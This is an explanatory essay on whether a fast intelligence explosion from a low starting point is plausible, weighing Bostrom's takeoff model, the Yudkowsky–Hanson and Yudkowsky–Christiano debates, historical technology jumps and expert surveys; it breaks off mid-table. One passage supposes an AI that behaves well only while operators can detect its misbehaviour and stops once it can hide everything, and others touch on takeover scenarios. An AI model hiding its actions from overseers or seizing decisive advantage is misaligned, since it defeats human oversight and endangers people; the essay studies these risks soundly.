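# Is a sudden intelligence explosion from a low starting point plausible? The scenario and expert views of AI progress

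## What does the narrow scenario claim?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, each round making the next one faster or larger. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s and still disagree about what would set it off, how long it would take and whether it could happen. In the strictest version, AI has barely changed the world when a single project builds a system that can improve its own software. The system improves itself repeatedly and, within days, weeks or a few months, becomes superintelligent, far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

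"The narrow scenario" is a convenient name for this version. "Narrow" describes the scenario and is unrelated to "narrow AI", the field's term for systems that do one kind of task, such as playing chess.

### Good's argument

The basic reasoning comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes two precursors, Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and Good's own 1959 description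 of the mechanism.

Good's passage skips a step between one better machine and an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any human can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. Chalmers then laid out the argument in stages: human-level AI will come, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will come soon after, and superintelligence will come soon after that, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops it. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable and noted that some people would say days for the last stage.

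Good did not say in that passage how long the explosion would take, or claim that one project would carry it out alone. He also started from a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, which is roughly what people now mean by superintelligence. The narrow scenario starts from a far less capable machine, which must first reach the level where Good's argument begins.

### Takeoff, fast and slow

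Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but when human-level AI arrives and how fast AI improves afterward are different questions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separated them and supplied most of the vocabulary still in use. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In Bostrom's version, it begins when a machine matches a typical adult who has access to modern information sources and tools, and ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined, a higher threshold than most later writers set. Takeoff may include a "crossover", the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's.

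Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last:

- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries. Governments have time to negotiate treaties, train experts and learn from mistakes.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years. Existing institutions can respond, but there is too little time to build new ones, and a project might keep its progress secret.
- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", Bostrom wrote.

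The narrow scenario takes in the whole of the fast class and the quick end of the moderate one. Bostrom conceded that such speeds look fanciful, since the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries and the Agricultural Revolution longer still. He nevertheless thought a slow takeoff improbable, and organised his reasons around a formula:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

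Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement to the system takes. If a project doubles its effort while the next gains become twice as hard to find, the pace stays the same. Recalcitrance often rises because researchers make the easy improvements first, but Bostrom pointed out that it can also fall, as with a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the edges are done and then easier again as the last pieces go in.

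After the crossover, optimization power grows mainly as the system becomes more intelligent, rather than when people hire more researchers or buy more computers. If *I* is the system's intelligence, *R* is recalcitrance, and the system's design effort is *cI*, a fixed multiple of its intelligence, then intelligence grows at the rate *cI/R*. With *R* constant, that growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69*R/c*. Bostrom thought this might be mere seconds in some cases. But he also called the formula "merely qualitative", since there is no agreed way to measure intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so it gives no specific doubling time without values for *R* and *c*.

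Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, tried to write out the full argument in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace 2014). Her version needed several premises for which she gave no page in Bostrom's chapter, including that the ratio of effort to difficulty stays high until crossover and that recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. It concludes that human-level AI would probably become superintelligent "within minutes to years", so even if every premise is true, the argument gives no reason to expect a week rather than three years. Grace did not think the argument held, and asked readers whether she had been unfair to it.

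### Five claims in one

It helps to break the narrow scenario into parts that can be true or false separately:

1. **A feedback loop.** AI contributes to the work of making better AI.
2. **Self-sustaining acceleration.** Each gain in capability comes sooner than the last, without a growing supply of people or chips from outside.
3. **Short duration.** Takeoff lasts days to a few months.
4. **One project acting alone.** A single group goes through takeoff while everyone else stays roughly where they were.
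5. **A standing start.** When the process begins, AI has not yet noticeably sped up research or changed the economy.

This is a working definition, and nobody in the literature states the scenario in exactly these five parts. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses three: a quantity that grows, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a break in human history as a result.

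The feedback loop is the easiest part to accept. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces its more capable successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense, the loop already exists. Ord's examples include an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI training, and systems that help write the code for new ones.

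A feedback loop can exist but have little effect. Grace imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The loop speeds up progress substantially only if the product supplies most of what goes into making the next product.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a study from the research group Forethought, describe how automating AI research could bring a burst of progress that then slows because the feedback loop is too weak. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If that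 number is above one, progress speeds up by itself. The acceleration would also have to continue for a long time. Thorstad points to world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Even sustained acceleration may not be fast. Its speed depends largely on the generation time, which is how long a system takes to build its improved successor. Davidson and colleagues put the training time for a new leading model at about three months. A takeoff lasting days would end before one such model finished training, so it would have to come from faster changes, such as adjusting a finished model or rewriting the software around it. Ord notes that some of these improvement loops take only seconds, but expects their gains to run out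 quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that Bostrom's minutes-to-days takeoff "now seems very unlikely". They add that the language models of early 2025 were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older debate, yet superintelligence had not followed. Bostrom's own model of explosive growth was also slower than minutes to days. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model first doubles after 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. The slower end of the narrow scenario, a takeoff over weeks to months, remains more worth debating than one that takes an afternoon.

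The claim about one project is separate from the claim about speed. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could go through a rapid takeoff side by side. Bostrom listed the share of the world economy taking part as a separate question from how steep the takeoff is. In a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson illustrated the single-project version with "UberTool", an imagined firm that keeps improving its own tools in a closed loop until it bursts out upon the world. A faster takeoff does make a single leader more likely, since a rival a few months behind falls further behind in capability when each month brings more progress.

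The last part of the scenario is the low starting point. Bostrom allowed for small clandestine teams, "nine hackers in a basement", and for a program that runs on a PC until its owners scale it up a thousandfold for a million dollars. A leap from there to superintelligence would be a discontinuity, a jump in capability equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of such a leap. The alternative is a gradual transition in which AI takes over a little of the research, then more, then nearly all.

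Davidson and colleagues suggest a way to time the ramp-up in AI's contribution to research. It begins when adding 1% more AI labour speeds up research a tenth as much as adding 1% more human labour, and ends when it speeds up research nine tenths as much. They think this could take anything from months to decades. If it takes years, the scenario's claim of a low starting point is false, however fast progress is afterwards.

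The narrow scenario requires all five parts to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. For example, if each part had a four in five chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have about a one in three chance.

### Wider versions

Most current work on intelligence explosions concerns something broader. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves:

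- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and everything else apart from the chips.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips mean more compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them or test research ideas.
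- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine the raw materials as well.

They expect AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it. Chip research relies on know-how that passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and chip production needs advanced robots. The delays lengthen in the same order. Training a model takes about three months, making a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

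The loops could produce three kinds of explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone sustain the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed. An AI-technology explosion also needs chip research, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, either of the larger explosions could still happen. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits, with large uncertainty, and that chips leave room for substantial further gains.

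MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take a still wider view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even without a software feedback loop.

The table lists the beliefs each version requires. The percentages are Davidson and colleagues' very rough odds that progress would accelerate, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

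| Version | What AI must take over | Self-sustaining acceleration | Speed | One project alone | Standing start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scenario | Software research in one project | Required | Days to a few months | Required | Required |
| Software explosion (Davidson and colleagues) | All AI research and engineering | Required; about 50% likely | Months, in their rapid case | Possible | Not required |
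| AI-technology explosion | The above, plus chip research | Required; about 75% likely | Slower, with many months to print new chips | Unlikely; the supply chain spans several countries | Not required |
| Full-stack explosion | The above, plus chip production | Required; about 90% likely | Slow at first, with years to build factories | Very unlikely | Not required |
| Century in a decade (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Much of human research | Not required | About ten years | Not required | Not required |

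Popular accounts often conflate these versions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, opens by listing "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as terms for one event, machines surpassing human intelligence. She adds that an explosion also implies a definite trigger and very rapid growth. But her evidence that people expect one soon includes the view of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. That forecast concerns only when superintelligence might arrive, so it is consistent with both a week-long takeoff at the end of the five years and a steady climb throughout them.

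She also cites a survey of AI researchers that defined an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI had automated most research and development. That definition would include a four-year process spread over a dozen companies in an economy that AI had already transformed. A researcher could think such a process likely and still give the narrow scenario almost no chance.

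## Why would self-improvement start suddenly, and what do critics reply?

Most of the arguments for a sudden start come from Yudkowsky. The best-known replies come from Hanson, who debated him in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for a gradual takeoff in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano and Yudkowsky then debated the question in an online chat in September 2021. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano. Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, but machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading. Christiano thought a gradual takeoff more likely, but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

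### A chain reaction

Good was certain of an explosion, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated it as an open question about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more processors, run faster or improve its own algorithms. The return is the extra thinking it gains from that effort, which it can then use in the same way.

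He illustrated the idea with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, every burst dies out. Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept climbing. With *k* at only 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

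The reaction in the pile grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same *k* by themselves, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applied the word "prompt" to AI systems that can reinvest their gains immediately, for example by rewriting their code or renting processors, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

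Yudkowsky used the pile to separate three possible futures. If *k* is below one, self-improvement fizzles out, perhaps because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. If *k* is far above one and a single system quickly reinvests its gains, that system undergoes an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and uranium's behavior is not evidence that AI has a *k* above one.

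In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replied that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. In a later chat between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops are not so smooth. He said that a nuclear pile with a *k* of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a *k* of 1.001, and that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

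Crossing the threshold of *k* = 1 has a sudden effect in a uranium pile because thousands of rounds of fission pass every second. Over a hundred rounds, a *k* of 0.999 shrinks the count by about 10% and a *k* of 1.001 raises it by about 10%. At 1.001, doubling takes about 700 rounds. If one round of AI self-improvement takes an hour, doubling takes about a month. If a round takes three months, roughly the training time of a new leading model, doubling takes more than 170 years. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or *k* keeps rising well past one.

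Yudkowsky did expect it to keep rising, because a smarter AI should be better at improving itself. He predicted that any self-improving system would either stall or break through, and that the border between the two "need not be wide". He did not estimate its width or commit to a speed. He said the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be seconds, days, months or years.

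### From ape brains to human brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of human intelligence. He drew two conclusions from it, the first being that minds do not get steeply harder to improve as they get better. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each gain had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second period should have been much longer than the first, but it was shorter.

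He conceded that these fossils are arbitrary markers and that nobody can say exactly how much minds improved between them. He had a better argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, but they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Natural selection did all this without foresight. By the standard formulas, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and would take about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Engineers can plan ahead, and an AI working on itself would get better at the work as it improved. Yudkowsky reasoned that if such a slow process could keep improving minds at a steady rate, a process sped up by its own results should improve them explosively.

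His other conclusion is more relevant to whether self-improvement would start suddenly. Human brains look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, yet humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology and less than 10% of the impact. If AI works the same way, a small improvement to a system just short of human level could give it most of its power.

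Christiano disputes this second conclusion. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion to his essay, he called the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were good at designing technology, doing science or building on one another's knowledge, because it works on individuals and these skills mainly benefit large groups over many generations. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills could therefore go unused for millions of years.

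AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems. If some ability makes an AI much more useful, they have a strong reason to add it early, even in a crude form. An AI at the chimpanzee's level would be very different from a chimpanzee, because people would have designed it to be as useful as possible. Christiano thought such a system would give its owner a decisive advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018.

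Yudkowsky answered that the human case shows what is possible, whatever natural selection favoured. Abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were enough for nuclear engineering, and the change took relatively few genes. AI developers might come across a similarly small step with similarly wide effects.

Developers might also overlook a missing ingredient for a long time, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers today leave most of the detailed design to an automatic training process whose results they understand poorly, which makes a missing ingredient harder to spot.

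Some abilities may become valuable abruptly even if developers are looking for them. Ngo gives the example of individuals copying skills from one another. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the skill lasts for twice as many copies on average, so a small gain in accuracy lets a culture accumulate knowledge much faster.

Ngo saw two assumptions in Christiano's reply and gave very rough odds for each. He put 50% on the existence of simple changes that would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% on developers continually pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Christiano needs only a weaker version of the second assumption, because developers can miss some improvements without causing a sudden takeoff, as long as the ones they miss are rarely enormous.

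Christiano's explanation makes the gap between chimpanzees and humans much weaker evidence for a jump in AI. It does not affect the claim that minds did not get steeply harder to improve, but that claim is compatible with a smooth takeoff. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so the comparison gives no particular reason to expect a takeoff of days or months.

### A missing insight, or idle hardware

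Yudkowsky described three possible triggers for a sudden start. Researchers might find a basic insight that lets an AI understand and redesign more of its own workings. A collection of self-modifying programs might by chance begin a series of improvements that does not level off. Or somebody with money might run an existing program on far more computing power than anyone had tried before.

Better algorithms and more hardware can each make the other more useful. New software can immediately draw on the world's existing computers, a reserve that AI researchers call a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky worried that an incautious group might get exciting early results and then try the same program on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

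In the 2021 chat he sketched how this might happen. Somebody builds an AI with roughly a chimpanzee's perception, memory and skills, then adds the ability to reflect. Evolution would take a very long time to produce a version of such a brain a hundred times larger, but the project only has to use a hundred times as many chips. Some of the AI's thoughts could also run 10,000 times as fast as a human's. The result would have more effective brainpower than the people who designed it, and could design something smarter.

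Hanson thought this picture gave too much credit to single insights. His 2008 posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013); "foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement. In the posts, he looked for a real counterpart to UberTool, his imaginary self-improving firm, and chose the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an astonished audience.

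Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and had a skilled team working on the right feedback loop. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the team. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

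If progress comes from many small insights that spread easily, no team can get far ahead by having one of them first. Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull away from the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. Leaks and shared standards keep competitors closer together. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the outcomes of farming and industry were much less lopsided. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

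Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak, because a better computer mouse does not improve its user's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own algorithms becomes a better AI researcher. But he accepted that sharing matters. In his 2013 report he compared China's economy, then growing at about 8% a year, with Australia's, growing at about 3%. China could grow faster because it was importing knowledge from other countries. Chimpanzees could not catch up with our ancestors in the same way, since no genes passed between them.

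Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like separate species, with designs so different that one project could make little use of another's improvements. The rapid progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers share their improvements, made him take Hanson's view more seriously. Events since then have favoured Hanson on this point, because the leading developers have converged on one basic design, the transformer, and an idea that works for one of them will often work for the others.

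Christiano also replied to the hardware argument on financial grounds. He argued that if a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that was merely very profitable. In his view, a sudden hundredfold increase in computing power is possible only if nobody has been spending seriously before.

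AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players sooner than most people expected. Christiano thought this happened because a large laboratory had entered a field in which individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI can do AI research, leaving little room for anyone to outspend the field in the same way. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the industry had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

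Yudkowsky replied that investors can spend a great deal and still miss the best idea. When AlphaGo appeared, many companies were paying for better software, but no other group of comparable size and backing was building anything like it. Similarly, he argued, the decisive approach to AI could fall outside the main focus of a trillion-dollar industry, and one company might spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

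This could happen, but it makes the hardware argument harder to defend. The neglected approach would have to overtake systems that a whole industry had spent years improving, and do so before its first good results attracted competitors.

### Predecessors that hardly matter

Yudkowsky also argues that change can be discontinuous even though the decisive AI will have predecessors, because they may have little effect on the world. An hour before the Chicago nuclear pile reached the critical point, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first successful powered aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, but in Yudkowsky's account only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods.

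Sometimes the threshold depends on conditions outside the AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. A small difference in ability can also completely change an AI's behaviour if it determines whether the AI can avoid detection. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave well, since they would probably catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

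Christiano answered that earlier systems would be able to do practically the same thing as the decisive one, only more slowly. If an AI can become superintelligent in a day, he argued, then an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were improving AI at about the same speed. He thought AI would then take about a year to double its impact, rather than weeks.

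Christiano also described how progress might accelerate once AI has doubled the whole field's speed. AI might double the speed again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only by Yudkowsky's standards, and "continuous, but fast", from the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, is a better label. But Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start.

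*Takeoff speeds* proposes a test to distinguish the two views: whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. When the two men talked, the world economy was growing at 3% or 4% a year, which doubles output in about twenty years. If the four-year doubling comes first, AI will have transformed the economy well before the fastest part of the takeoff, and the claim that takeoff starts suddenly from a low level will be false.

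Yudkowsky, by contrast, mainly expected growth of around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that there would be no warning in the growth figures because regulation and bureaucracy stop clever technology from having much effect on the economy. He agreed that a year of 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied a general form of the test to the past. By this standard, growth is sudden if output doubles without first doubling over a period four times as long. World output seems to have done this only twice, between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though any estimate of output that long ago is rough. Even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard.

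The test could be misleading in a way that neither side can easily fix. AI might greatly speed up research inside a few companies while regulation kept it out of most of the economy. Yudkowsky's prediction that output won't double over four years would then come true, even though the takeoff had been gradual for everyone working on AI.

### How often has technology jumped?

Both men drew on the history of technology, so it matters how often sudden jumps have happened. AI Impacts tried to count them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each invention, they found a measurable trend, such as the weight of the largest ships, and compared every new record with the value expected from the earlier trend.

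AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. It has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Fifteen trends had at least one large jump, and 12 had one that was also robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

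| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
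| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

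The transatlantic flight shows how Yudkowsky's thresholds work in practice. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because they could not fly far enough. When one could, the record jumped to reflect all of that progress at once.

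Crossing the threshold did cause a jump, but anyone following aeroplanes rather than transatlantic records would have seen it coming. Grace similarly says that an observer could have predicted the jump in intercontinental missiles from the steady progress of rockets.

Other findings fit Christiano's view better. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for other trends. Nuclear weapons hugely increased the energy in a given weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive energy cheaper. These findings are what we would expect if jumps happen mostly in qualities that people are not mainly trying to improve, although Grace lists the effect of direct effort on jumps as a question for further research.

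Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, was also only a few years ahead of its trend.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or roughly 1% per decade. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper limit. Its description of its methods (AI Impacts, 2019) says the group had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for discontinuous ones. Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

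However, the 1% figure is a poor estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a field that is already moving fast needs a larger improvement to jump the same number of years. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a thousand, and a hundred-year jump by about 10³⁰. AI Impacts would classify even a thousandfold gain in one month as moderate.

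The cases also lack the feedback loop that Yudkowsky's argument depends on, because bridges, missiles and superconductors don't design their own successors. The study gives a reason to doubt that human engineers will produce a huge leap in AI with a single invention, but it provides much less evidence about whether a feedback loop could produce one afterwards.

### The gradual rise of language models

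Language models have given the two sides a new case to argue over since 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which could attempt a wide range of tasks. Codex, a version for writing computer code, followed in 2021, shortly before Yudkowsky and Christiano talked. Christiano called Codex almost useless, but predicted that a succession of coding assistants, each a little less bad than the last, would make programming much faster well before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

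Christiano's prediction has held up well. He expected weaker AI systems to matter a great deal before any takeoff, which Yudkowsky doubted. Language models have improved generation by generation, and by 2026 AI was measurably speeding up the work of AI researchers. This evidence counts most against the idea of a takeoff from a low starting point, because any takeoff from here would begin with AI already helping to build AI.

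The same history counts against Hanson's view. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected AI to consist of specialised systems for different domains, but GPT-3 showed that one fairly simple design could handle many kinds of task. Yudkowsky admitted that he was wrong too, because events between 2015 and 2020 departed even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky had predicted. Language models therefore support Yudkowsky's view that a broadly capable system can be simple, and Christiano's view that such systems become useful gradually.

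Yudkowsky had already answered in 2021 that, however sudden the takeoff, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed towards it. An explosion can still follow programs that write simple games or predict the shapes of proteins. The decisive system might be the first to find the real core of general intelligence, or the first to push *k* above one. Progress could be smooth until that system appeared and still jump when it did. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI became important over ten years without any such system, and Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised.

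The answer is consistent, but it allows for almost any history before the end, so no particular history would support it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view made hardly any distinctive predictions, and the two ended the conversation without agreeing on a bet.

Suppose, for illustration, that gradual progress since 2020 was 90% likely if Christiano is right and 50% likely if Yudkowsky is. Someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff should lower it to a little over one in five. Gradual progress so far is weaker evidence about how quickly a takeoff would end, because the accelerating process Christiano describes would also look steady in its early years.

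## What have surveys and interviews of AI researchers found?

The debate between Yudkowsky and his critics involved only a handful of people, but since 2012 several groups have asked hundreds of AI researchers related questions. None asked directly about the narrow scenario. The closest question was how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and the typical respondent gave about a 10% chance that it would take two years or less.

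### Superintelligence within two years

The 10% figure comes from a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited about 550 people and received 170 responses. They defined human-level AI as a system that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that such a system will exist at some point, and to give the probability that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty.

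Each respondent chose a percentage from a list. The median answer was 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The 10% is the typical respondent's own probability, though people often mistake it for the share of experts who expect a fast takeoff, which Müller and Bostrom did not report. The mean answer for two years was 19%, almost twice the median, so a minority must have given much higher probabilities.

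The answers also varied between the four groups that Müller and Bostrom approached:

| Group | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
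| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The second group supplied 42% of the responses, and its members had gathered because they wanted the field to return to building general AI. The most-cited authors gave a probability for two years that was a third of that group's.

A two-year window is much longer than the narrow scenario allows, but the answers still put an upper limit on that scenario's probability. Anyone who expects superintelligence within three months of human-level AI must also expect it within two years, so a consistent respondent can't give the narrow scenario a higher probability than their two-year answer. Their probability should be lower, because the narrow scenario also requires a single project and a low starting point. For the median respondent, the upper limit was 10%, even assuming that human-level AI arrives. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts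 gave a fast takeoff a low probability.

### Is the explosion argument right?

AI Impacts, which ran the study of sudden jumps in technology, has run three surveys of researchers who published at leading machine learning venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys each covered two conferences. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and received 2,778 responses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). To keep the 2023 survey short, AI Impacts gave each person only some of the questions, so about 300 people answered those on an intelligence explosion.

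The starting point in these surveys is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. Human-level AI here means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assumed that this will happen at some point and estimated what would follow. They also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. The medians hardly moved in seven years:

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
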